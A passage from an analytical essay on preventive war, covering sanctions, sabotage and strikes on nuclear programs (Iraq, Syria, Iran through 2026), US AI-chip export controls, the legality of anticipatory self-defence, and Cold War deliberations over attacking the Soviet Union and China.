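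Secrecy also weakens the case for waiting because new evidence may not resolve the uncertainty. Suppose a government thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival has a hidden weapons program, and inspectors then find nothing. Its estimate should fall to 32% if it believes inspectors would miss such a program one time in five, but only to 65% if it believes they would miss it four times in five. A government that expects deception can therefore receive months of accurate reports and hardly change its mind, which may be part of what happened over Iraq. It may then attack on suspicion, as Debs and Monteiro's model predicts.

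Long-range forecasts deserve the most doubt. Silverstone cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research to argue that experts predict international events no better than chance. Tetlock himself wrote that the experts in his study beat chance over short periods, but that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Ship tonnage is easier to forecast than politics, as Japan's navy showed. But a leader considering preventive war also has to predict whether the rival will use its new strength, how it will fight and when it will give up, and a good tonnage forecast is little help with those questions.

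## What do states do instead of going to war?

A state that fears a rival's growth can do many things short of war. It can arm, find allies, refuse to sell the rival what it needs, sabotage the rival's projects or bomb a single installation. Like the arms limits in Chadefaux's model, these measures can prevent war without completely stopping the state's decline.

A measure that merely delays a state's decline prevents war only if the state can keep repeating it, or if something else changes in the meantime, such as the rival's government. In the first section's worked example, fighting at once is worth 5.6 to the declining state. Suppose sabotage delays the fall in its chance of winning by one period. The state can then still fight next period with a 70% chance of winning, which makes waiting worth up to 6.04, so it waits. When the delay ends, it faces the original choice again and attacks.

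States can arm or form alliances to offset a rival's growth, though neither slows that growth. Britain answered Germany's battle fleet by building ships faster than Germany could, and by 1912 Germany was shifting money back to its army. France couldn't match Germany's population, so in 1894 it completed an alliance with Russia. The alliance made France safer, but it also created the threat of a two-front war, which German generals feared in 1914.

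Sanctions and technology denial slow the rival, which can provoke it. The American oil embargo of 1941 provoked Japan, whose navy could not sail without oil. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies also restricted sales of advanced technology to communist countries, but Soviet forces could operate without Western machinery, and the Soviet Union never went to war over the restrictions. Denial seems most dangerous when it takes away something the target already depends on and leaves it time to fight.

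### Attacks on nuclear programs

Attempts to stop nuclear weapons programs are the best-documented substitutes for war, because researchers have listed both the attacks governments carried out and those they considered but rejected. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied all the cases they could find from 1941 to 2000.

There were 16 attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007. Most were part of a war already under way, such as the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway and Iraq's raids on Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) count only two peacetime strikes, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. A broader definition of peacetime would include the American strikes on Iraqi plants in 1993 and 1998, after the Gulf War, bringing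 the total to four.

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* also describes governments that seriously considered attacking a state without nuclear weapons. The table combines the cases that arose outside a war with the two peacetime raids.

| State considering an attack | Target | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | Early 1960s | No attack |
| Egypt | Israel | 1967 | No attack on the nuclear site |
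| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | The United States declined to help |
| Israel | Iraq | 1981 | Attack |
| India | Pakistan | 1982–87 | Approved once, then called off |
| Pakistan | India | 1984 | No attack |
| South Korea | North Korea | 1991 | No attack |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 | A diplomatic agreement |
| Israel | Syria | 2007 | Attack |

Two of these nine pairs (22%) ended in an attack. The rate would be lower if we counted each occasion separately, since India considered attacking at least three times. It would be lower still if we included programs that nobody thought of bombing. Israel left Algeria's nuclear plants alone, for example, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war.

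Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states are more likely to attack a nuclear program if they think its owner might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive. A history of violent conflict or an authoritarian government makes leaders fear this. The risk of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. This is hard to reconcile with some of Fuhrmann's own cases, since American officials left Chinese and North Korean plants alone partly because they expected the military consequences to be too serious. The statistical result may only mean that leaders accept serious consequences when they feel threatened enough.

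*Unfair fights* (Schub 2017) also studies nuclear programs, and finds that the risk of preventive conflict is greatest between very unequal rivals. A poster of an earlier version gives figures for 113 cases. When the two sides were about as evenly matched as Egypt and Iraq, the estimated chance of preventive conflict was 16%. When the declining state was as dominant as the United States was over Iraq, the chance was 21 percentage points higher, or about 37%. These rates cover conflict between the rivals generally, so they are higher than the short list of peacetime raids might suggest. Schub considered the result encouraging for the United States and China, because it takes a much larger power shift for bargaining to fail between two states near parity.

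In *All Options on the Table*, Whitlark (2021) gives more weight to individual leaders. She compares American presidents and Israeli prime ministers and argues that only those who think nuclear proliferation is destabilizing will consider using force against it. Kennedy and Johnson, for instance, faced the same Chinese program. Kennedy had long feared new nuclear arsenals and doubted that anyone could deter Mao, so he had officials study military options. Johnson was less worried and let China's first test go ahead in 1964.

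In *Article Review 91*, a review of Whitlark's earlier article on the subject, Volpe (2018) finds this contrast less clear. Johnson inherited the studies that Kennedy had ordered, so he did not need to request his own, and he may simply have thought it was too late to stop China. Volpe also doubts that optimism explains why attacks are rare, because few American leaders have been optimistic about proliferation. Senior officials under George H. W. Bush ruled out force against North Korea even though several of them were well-known pessimists. Leaders' beliefs may better explain who considers an attack than why so few attacks happen.

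### Osirak and Syria

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that without the strike, Saddam Hussein "would have produced his three, four, five bombs". France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and international inspectors monitored it, so Iraq would have struggled to use it for weapons.

Defenders of the raid point out that it destroyed the reactor at the centre of Iraq's program and that France then refused further nuclear help. Critics reply that it turned a fairly unfocused effort into a secret and much more determined one, which was close to producing a weapon when the Gulf War interrupted it in 1991. Both could be right, since the raid closed one route to a bomb and pushed Iraq towards others that were harder for outsiders to detect. Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, but nobody knows how fast it would have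 progressed if the reactor had survived. The evidence that Iraq tried harder after the raid seems stronger than the evidence that the raid gained Israel much time.

Israel's strike on Syria's reactor at al Kibar was a clearer success. In 2007 Israel asked the United States to bomb the reactor, but President Bush thought that attacking without warning or a public justification would "create severe blowback". Israel bombed it that September, before it was operational. Few leaders condemned the raid, and Syria bulldozed the remains.

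Both programs depended on one main facility, and neither country was about to build a bomb. Attackers have generally gained the most time by striking early, but this is also when they have the least proof of a threat.

### Iran, from sanctions to war

The United Nations began imposing sanctions over Iran's nuclear program in 2006, and American and European sanctions later cut deeply into the country's oil exports. Around 2010 a computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, but Iran replaced them. In attacks that Iran blamed on Israel, assassins killed four Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012 and a fifth, the senior weapons scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in 2020.

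In 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% in return for sanctions relief. President Trump left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the next year. In April 2021, days after an explosion at its main enrichment plant, Iran started enriching to 60%, short of the roughly 90% needed for a bomb. By June 2025 it had roughly 440 kilograms of the 60% material, according to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*.

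Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, commanders and scientists on June 13, 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran might be able to build a bomb within months. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. Trump said afterwards that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment sites.

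The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). But Iran has not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) return to the bombed sites, so they can't account for the uranium. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the attack. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing began, and in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

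The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. Trump and Netanyahu repeatedly named destroying the nuclear program as one of their main aims, alongside the claim of an imminent threat described in the first section. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials. Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026) reported that the IAEA's assessment of the program had hardly changed three months later. The new strikes may still have done damage, since inspectors couldn't visit the sites to check. In August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that Iran might still have enough 60% enriched uranium for up to ten bombs if it were enriched further.

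In June the two governments signed a memorandum meant to end the war, but by early December talks had stalled. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that they were still exchanging strikes, less intensely than at first, and that the United States was blockading Iranian ports. Trump had said in November that he saw no need for a nuclear deal, and Iranian officials refused to send the uranium abroad, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026). The attacks have destroyed much of Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they have not secured the uranium it had already enriched.

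### Did the substitutes fail?

Iran did not build a bomb in the nearly two decades between the first United Nations sanctions and the attack of June 2025. It is hard to know how much of the delay came from sanctions and sabotage, because Iran's leaders may never have decided to build one. The 2015 agreement limited enrichment more tightly than anything else, but it lasted only until a new American president abandoned it. Sabotage may even have hastened the crisis, since Iran began enriching uranium to 60% soon after the explosion in 2021.

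The timing of the attack also suggests that opportunity mattered. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60% for four years by June 2025, so if the failure of substitutes were the whole explanation, an attack in 2022 or 2023 would have made about as much sense. But Iran became less able to defend itself during 2024. Israel badly damaged Iran's air defences and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah, and in December rebels overthrew the friendly government in Syria.

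In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack less likely than media coverage implied, partly because Israel and Iran had no history of direct war. The first such attack came 13 years later, after the two countries had exchanged direct strikes in 2024. Fuhrmann and Kreps also doubted that bombing would work, because Iran had spread out its facilities and might have others that attackers didn't know about. The missing uranium and the plant at Isfahan support much of that warning.

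The June 2025 campaign was meant to replace a longer war, but it delayed one by only eight months. The damage to the plants reduced the immediate danger, but the campaign also ended inspections, which left the attackers less certain about what remained. This resembles the problem in Debs and Monteiro's model, in which a government attacks because it suspects a hidden program.

In Iran's case, substitutes for war seem to have delayed a decision until a much stronger coalition had a good opportunity to attack. This fits Schub's finding about unequal rivals. If we add the United States and Israel to the table as states that considered attacking Iran, 4 of 11 pairs (36%) ended in an attack. But none of the four targets was a great power or could retaliate with a nuclear weapon.

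### American controls on AI chips

Great powers currently restrict each other's access to technology more often than they bomb each other. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China since October 2022. Chinese companies could partly avoid the restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

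Losing this access could slow Chinese developers considerably. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources saying that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas access entirely. But the controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, and if it succeeded, the United States would have less to withhold. China has retaliated with its own export controls, including on rare earth metals that American manufacturers need.

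Here the leading state is using denial to stay ahead, so the preventive motive could arise in the state that the controls hold back, as it did in Japan in 1941. But Japan's oil was running out, whereas the chips China already owns keep working, so the controls alone don't give Chinese leaders the same kind of deadline. They might see a deadline if they came to believe that the United States was about to gain a permanent lead in AI.

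## Do law and the expected aftermath hold states back?

Preventive war is illegal under the usual reading of the United Nations Charter of 1945. Article 2(4) bans the threat or use of force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force, and under Article 51 a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

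Lawyers disagree about how soon a state may act in self-defence. On the strictest view, it has to wait until it is attacked. Many lawyers would let it act against an attack that is about to happen, and a few would also let it act against a danger that might develop later. According to Middle East Eye, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic thinks the UN Charter rules out this last option.

The usual test for using force before being attacked is older than the UN Charter. In 1837 British forces crossed from Canada and burned an American steamer, the Caroline, that was supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". This test allows some preemptive attacks but rules out preventive ones, because a state that is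 worried about the next decade has time to deliberate.

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, President George W. Bush's government argued that this was too strict. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, it claimed that the United States could act against terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction even if it didn't know when or where they would attack. It called this preemption, but acting against a threat with no known date is closer to prevention.

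In 2004, a High-level Panel appointed by the UN secretary-general agreed that a state could act alone against an imminent attack. If the threat was more distant, the state should take its evidence to the Security Council, which could authorize preventive action. The panel thought that letting one state act alone against a distant threat would mean letting every state do so. Under this approach, a state can legally wage preventive war if the Council approves, but each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution authorizing war against itself.

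### Was "imminent" stretched over Iran?

Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, defended the June 2025 attack on Iran in an annex to Danon's *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (2025). He called Iran's nuclear and missile programs an "existential and imminent threat" and described the attack as the last chance to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons.

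This resembles a test that the American law professor Michael Schmitt proposed in 2003. He would allow a state to strike first if its enemy has irrevocably decided to attack, is able to attack, and can't be stopped later. Three days after Israel attacked Iran in 2025, in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), he found a reasonable argument on each side. Iranian leaders had long called for Israel's destruction, and Iran could have hidden a finished bomb underground. But Iran had no bomb yet, and its next talks with the United States were two days away when Israel attacked.

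Sa'ar's argument is looser than Schmitt's test because it concerns the last chance to stop a rival from acquiring a weapon, rather than the last chance to stop an attack. Leaders who fear decline nearly always think their chance to act is disappearing, so Sa'ar's reasoning could justify almost any preventive strike as self-defence.

The American argument changed several times. In June 2025 the United States told the UN Security Council that it was defending Israel against a "potential nuclear device" (UN Security Council, *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i*, 2025). After the second attack, Ambassador Michael Waltz wrote that any analysis of imminence had to consider Iran's "decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct", and he listed examples going back to the seizure of the American embassy in 1979 (UN Security Council, *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from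 the Permanent Representative*, 2026). In April 2026 the State Department's legal adviser stopped relying on imminence and argued that the United States and Israel were already at war with Iran, because the ceasefire of June 2025 had only paused the fighting (US State Department, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, 2026).

| Argument | When a state can strike |
|---|---|
| Webster, 1840s | When it has no other choice and no time to think |
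| Schmitt, 2003 | At the last chance to stop an attack the enemy has decided on |
| Sa'ar, June 2025 | At the last chance to stop a dangerous weapon |
| Waltz, March 2026 | When the threat looks imminent in light of decades of hostility |
| State Department, April 2026 | At any time, if an earlier war never ended |

The word "imminent" was clearly used too broadly. A long record of hostility may show that a government will attack one day, but it doesn't show that an attack is near. According to the advocacy group DAWN (2026), Pentagon briefers told congressional staff the day after the February attack that Iran had not been planning to strike American forces unless Israel attacked first.

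The claim that the war was still going on avoids this problem, but the secretary of defense had announced "the end of the 12-day war" in June 2025, as Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) points out. Its author once helped draft such letters for the American government. Some lawyers accept the claim, and Völkerrechtsblog's *Evaluating Israel's Strikes in Iran* (2025) had already made a similar argument for Israel's first attack. But if a ceasefire leaves both sides free to resume fighting whenever talks fail, old enemies would hardly need a new justification for a preventive attack.

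Most international lawyers thought the 2026 attack was illegal, according to Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), by the law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen. Even Schmitt, writing with two colleagues shortly before the attack began, saw no justification like the one he had considered in 2025.

### Do states obey the law or just cite it?

A skeptic would say that states attack when it benefits them and find a legal justification afterwards. The American record on Iran fits this fairly well. The State Department published its fullest legal argument almost two months after the war began. The reported reasons for the timing of the attack also had nothing to do with law. *An Unserious Justification* cites reports that Trump nearly attacked in January 2026 but waited because Israel and American commanders thought their defences against retaliation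 weren't ready. The February timing reportedly depended on a chance to kill Iran's supreme leader.

A stronger argument for the skeptic is that declining powers rarely attacked their rivals even when states could legally go to war for almost any reason, as they could before the twentieth century. Britain accepted American demands in 1896 even though fighting over them would have broken no treaty law. So the UN Charter can't be the main reason preventive war has been rare over the long run, but it may have added to the restraint since 1945.

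Law can affect an attacker indirectly, through its allies. Britain at first refused to let the United States use its bases against Iran, according to Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026), and agreed only after Iran had fired on Gulf states that had not attacked it. In *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran* (2026), Keir Starmer limited the permission to destroying missiles that threatened those states and British citizens, and called this collective self-defence. PoliticsHome reported that he also said British action needed a "lawful basis and a viable thought-through plan". It is unclear how far Britain acted for legal rather than practical reasons, since Iran's retaliation had made the use of British bases both easier to justify and more useful to Britain.

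The United States attacked without the British bases, but losing an ally's help could matter in a closer decision. In the first section's worked example, fighting is worth 5.6 to the declining state and waiting is worth at most 5.32. If breaking the law would reduce the value of fighting by more than 0.28, or 5%, the state should wait. A weak norm can therefore prevent a war that is barely worth fighting, but it won't stop a government that expects to gain much more by fighting than by waiting.

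Other governments imposed a fairly small diplomatic penalty for the attack on Iran. Canada and Australia supported it within hours, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said it was "not the time to lecture our partners and allies". Spain, however, condemned the attack. In 1981, by contrast, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn Israel's raid on Iraq's reactor.

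Shany and Cohen suggest that many governments saw the 2026 attack as illegal but legitimate, partly because Iran's rulers had killed thousands of protesters that January. They also see signs that states are returning to the older idea of a right of self-preservation, which puts a state's survival before its legal obligations. They consider this dangerous because any government could abuse it, but they also blame the Security Council for leaving Israel to face the threat alone. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (Just Security, 2026), a critique of their article, rejects even this partial defence and calls the attack a war of aggression.

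### The American norm against preventive war

Silverstone gives norms a larger role. In *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007), he argues that for several decades after the Second World War, American leaders and citizens regarded an attack without an imminent threat as plain aggression, and that this belief restrained the United States as Soviet and Chinese power grew. The belief had weakened by the 1990s, and the government considered attacking North Korea in 1994 and invaded Iraq in 2003 with little of the earlier moral objection.

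In his later article, Silverstone writes that Secretary of Defense William Perry urged President Clinton in 1994 to bomb North Korea's nuclear facilities, warning that the danger would be much greater in two or three years. In 2015, Hillary Clinton said that as president she would not hesitate to use force if Iran tried to build a nuclear weapon. Newspapers covered the remark widely, but Silverstone found that hardly anyone debated the idea itself. By contrast, a general lost his post in 1950 for publicly favouring preventive war.

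The targets also changed. North Korea, Iraq and Iran were all far weaker than the Soviet Union, so American leaders could have become more willing to attack only because they expected to lose less. Another explanation comes from Brodie, whom Levy quotes. He thought in 1959 that Americans would support bold action "only in response to great anger or great fright", and that a rival's new weapons would not be enough. September 11 caused both anger and fright, so the Iraq war may show an exception to the norm as much as its decline.

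Schroeder argues that states are safer when they can expect others not to attack them just for growing stronger, and that a preventive war damages this expectation for everyone, including the attacker. In an October 2002 article for The American Conservative, he warned that the case for invading Iraq would justify almost any attack, including Austria-Hungary's on Serbia in 1914. A dominant state should worry most about this damage, since it benefits most from the existing international order.

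But the order is a shared good, which weakens the argument. The attacker gets the whole benefit of its war, while everyone shares the damage to the order. Schroeder also counts some wars to rescue a collapsing order as preventive, so concern for the order can restrain one government and give another a reason to attack.

### What private records could show

The most useful evidence would be a private discussion in which leaders expected an attack to succeed with acceptable consequences but rejected it because they thought it was wrong. Public statements can't prove that motive, since a government that holds back for practical reasons may still claim to be acting on principle.

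The secret recordings from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 come fairly close to showing that moral objections held a state back. President Kennedy's advisers discussed bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba without warning, and some objected that this would be another Pearl Harbor. His brother Robert, the attorney general, became one of the strongest opponents of a surprise attack on moral grounds, but on the first day he had wondered aloud about finding a pretext for invading Cuba. The air force also could not promise to destroy all the missiles, so there was a military reason not to attack as well as a moral one.

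A norm against attacking can also be so strong that no adviser dares propose an attack, in which case historians will find no record of anyone rejecting one. They could instead look for plans that officers prepared but never showed to ministers, or check whether a government consulted its lawyers before it decided or only after. They could also compare governments that had similar opportunities to attack but different attitudes to the law. These tests are difficult, and researchers have done little of this work.

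### Bismarck and the price of victory

States also have a practical reason for restraint, which Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox. A state can win a preventive war and end up less secure, because the defeated rival wants revenge and other states start to fear the winner.

His main example is Bismarck, who had fought Denmark, Austria and France between 1864 and 1871 and had no general objection to war. France's recovery alarmed him as much as it did Moltke. In early 1875 he banned horse exports to France after learning that the French wanted to buy 10,000 German horses. In April a Berlin newspaper suggested that Germany might have to attack.

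The reaction abroad was hostile. Queen Victoria compared Bismarck to Napoleon, "whom Europe had to join in putting down", and Prime Minister Benjamin Disraeli had his foreign secretary explore an alliance with Russia, and perhaps Austria and Italy, to contain Germany. Bismarck later wrote that other states had tolerated the new German empire only because its policy since the earlier wars had been peaceful. An attack on France might have united Russia, Austria and Britain against Germany.

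This account comes from memoirs Bismarck wrote after losing office, when he had reason to present himself as prudent. Some historians think he encouraged the war scare to frighten France and never meant to fight. His refusal to attack Russia in 1887–88 is better evidence of restraint, because he was resisting his generals. Moltke and his deputy, Alfred von Waldersee, took their case to the Kaiser without Bismarck present, and Waldersee reportedly went to Vienna in secret to promote the war.

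Bismarck said that even if Germany won, Russia would be "filled with hatred and desire for revenge", and Germany would be left between two defeated powers that were both strong enough to recover. He would not help Austria if it attacked Russia on its own. His reasons were political, and Silverstone's evidence doesn't show that he rejected attacking Russia as immoral.

The bargaining model leaves out this danger because it assumes that a winner keeps everything for good. In the worked example, a fairly small risk of losing it later is enough to stop the state from attacking. If a state that wins a preventive war has a 1% chance in each later period of losing everything to a vengeful rival or a new coalition, fighting is worth only about 5.14, so the state waits. If winning a later war would carry the same danger, waiting would also be worth less, and the risk would have to be a little over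 3% per period to prevent the attack.

Waldersee could have replied that Bismarck's restraint did not prevent the outcome he feared. France and Russia had become allies by 1894, and Germany fought both in 1914. But it's hard to blame the alliance on Bismarck's refusal to attack, because he had kept a treaty with Russia that his successors let lapse in 1890.

American leaders have used the same reasoning about Iran. Defense Secretary Robert Gates thought bombing would delay its nuclear program by only a year or two. In a private memo to President Bush in 2007, he warned that an attack would "guarantee that the Iranians will develop nuclear weapons, and seek revenge". Because the memo was private, it is better evidence than a speech would be that he was worried about the consequences of an attack.

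The first months of the 2026 war did not produce the hostile coalition that Bismarck feared. Iran fired on its Arab neighbours, and on March 11 the Security Council demanded that it stop, with China and Russia abstaining, according to the House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon's mandate*. Iran had few powerful friends before the war and lost sympathy by retaliating so widely. Bismarck, by contrast, was considering attacks on great powers, whose defeat would have alarmed the other great powers.

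## Do nuclear weapons stop preventive war between great powers?

Nuclear weapons could stop preventive war by making it too destructive to start, even for a state that is sure to win. In the first section's worked example, the declining state attacks if *p*₁ − δ*p*₂ is greater than (1 − δ)/(1 − *f*). Suppose δ is still 0.9 but a nuclear war would destroy nine-tenths of the flow, so *f* is 0.9. The right-hand side is then 0.1/0.1, or 1. The left-hand side can't be more than 1, because *p*₁ is a probability. So the declining state never attacks, even if it is certain to win today and certain to lose tomorrow. War would reduce the total value of the flow from 10 to 1, and the rising state can hand over that much in a single period of peace.

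This depends partly on patience. If the discount factor δ is 0.99 and the rising state makes the offers, a state with a 70% chance of winning attacks if it expects that chance to fall below about 61%, even though war destroys nine-tenths of the flow of benefits. But the model includes only damage to what the two states are dividing. A nuclear war could also kill the leaders who started it and most of the people they govern. If leaders count those losses, war may have negative value to them however patient they are.

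The more important assumption is that retaliation is certain, which requires the target to have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. Suppose instead that an attacker has a 50% chance, now or later, of destroying the target's weapons before they can be used. If it succeeds, the war destroys only 20% of the flow. The average loss is then 55%, and with δ at 0.9, a state with a 70% chance of winning attacks if that chance will fall below about 53%.

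Retaliation also has to be possible both before and after the shift. If the rival can't retaliate until next period, fighting now is still worth 5.6 to the declining state, as in the original example. Next period, a war would destroy nine-tenths of the flow, so a 60% chance of winning would be worth only 0.6. If the rising state makes the offers, waiting is worth at most 1.54, so the declining state does better by attacking now. If the declining state makes the offers, it has no need to attack, because its rival will be just as afraid of war. Nuclear weapons may therefore keep the peace once both sides have them, but make the years just before that more dangerous.

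### The American monopoly

The United States and the Soviet Union each considered attacking a rival whose nuclear forces were much weaker or did not yet exist.

| Attack considered | Attacker's forces | Target's forces |
|---|---|---|
| United States on the Soviet Union, 1950 | Nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft to deliver them | About five atomic bombs, no bomber that could reach the United States and return, and a large army in Europe |
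| United States on China, 1964 | Nearly 30,000 nuclear weapons | No nuclear weapons before October, and a very large army |
| Soviet Union on China, 1969 | About 10,000 nuclear weapons and 27 to 34 divisions near the border | Fewer than ten medium-range missiles, a few bombers and about 59 lightly armed divisions |

The United States was the only nuclear power until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The Office of Net Assessment's study names Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those whose logic pointed to a preventive war while the monopoly lasted. The historian Gian Gentile says the idea was also widespread among American planners, but that they often wrote about it cryptically because Americans liked to think they never struck first. The documents may therefore understate how many officials favoured it.

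President Truman made little use of the American nuclear monopoly, even for threats. The National Interest's *Gambling with the Fate of the World* notes that he did not threaten to use the bomb when Soviet troops were slow to leave Iran in 1946 or when the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948. He did send bombers to Britain during the blockade, but they weren't equipped to carry atomic weapons.

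The monopoly was also weaker than it sounds. The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. American planners also expected the Soviet army to overrun most of Western Europe if war came, so the United States faced retaliation even before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs.

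In 1950, NSC 68 considered four strategies: isolationism, war, carrying on as before, and a rapid build-up of Western strength. It recommended the build-up, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* recounts. It argued that a surprise attack would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. It added that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant, and that a satisfactory international order would be hard to build afterwards.

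The military objection weakened as the American arsenal grew. Trachtenberg found that worry about the changing nuclear balance influenced many officials who never openly called for war. American leaders were cautious in 1950 and 1951, when they thought a general war would go badly, and more willing to take risks by 1953. That year officials drafted a flat ban on using force against Soviet-bloc territory, and President Eisenhower asked them to remove it.

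In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that this would violate the country's founding principles. Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left starvation and ruin from the Elbe to Vladivostok. Late that year he approved a policy that ruled out preventive war.

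By 1954 Soviet bombers might have destroyed some American cities, so fear of nuclear retaliation probably contributed to the decision not to attack. It can't explain American restraint before the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949. The United States may have held back then partly because it had by far the larger economy and could answer a Soviet bomb by building more weapons. In Copeland's terms, its decline was not deep or unavoidable, and the choice of a build-up in NSC 68 fits this explanation well.

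### China's first bomb

China was a much weaker target than the Soviet Union, yet the United States did not attack it either. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) use declassified documents to show that President Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear program. One of his officials recalled him wondering whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese plants.

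In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests, including a blockade, sabotage, an invasion by Nationalist troops from Taiwan, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional bombing and the use of one tactical nuclear weapon. But General Curtis LeMay, who was known as a hawk, called overt force "unrealistic" in his covering memo. He expected retaliation and escalation, and pointed out that China might sign a ban under pressure and then break it. He thought force would work better if the Soviet Union approved.

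Kennedy therefore asked for Soviet help. In July 1963 his envoy, Averell Harriman, raised the matter with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who replied that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. In September the son of Taiwan's leader proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as the nuclear plant at Baotou without being shot down. The Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing in December. The plan required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

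Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, made the fullest case against attacking. In a 1963 study he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China and China could not do the same to the United States. In the bargaining model, a shift that small gives little reason to fight. In a second study, finished in April 1964, he estimated that an attack would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years. American intelligence might not have found all the plants, and China could retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He also expected a strong reaction abroad to an unprovoked attack.

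The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought this argument understated the danger. But on September 15, 1964, he and President Lyndon Johnson's other senior advisers decided it was better to let China test a bomb than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open the options of bombing the plants if war broke out for other reasons and of acting with the Soviet Union. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador told Bundy, in effect, that he took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on October 16.

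Burr and Richelson think President Johnson's wish to avoid a war with China mattered most, though he was also running as the peace candidate in an election weeks away. China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, but Soviet weapons may have mattered indirectly, since nobody could be sure the Soviet Union would stay out of a war over China.

The test also showed how easily an attack could have failed. American analysts had assumed that the first Chinese bomb would use plutonium, probably from Baotou, but it used enriched uranium. They also believed the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was behind schedule, when it had been producing enriched uranium since January. A raid on Baotou alone would have missed the Lanzhou plant.

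### The Soviet Union and China in 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union had a similar choice, but by then China had a few nuclear weapons. On March 2, 1969, about 300 Chinese soldiers ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. Gerson (2010) argues in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* that Mao meant the attack as a warning to deter further Soviet pressure. Soviet leaders saw it as aggression. They sent tanks and rocket artillery to the island on March 15, and in August Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in an ambush in Xinjiang.

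Soviet newspapers and radio stations hinted at a nuclear attack on China, and Soviet officials asked foreign governments and communist parties how they would react. On August 18 a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear plants, a question like the one Harriman had asked the Soviets six years earlier.

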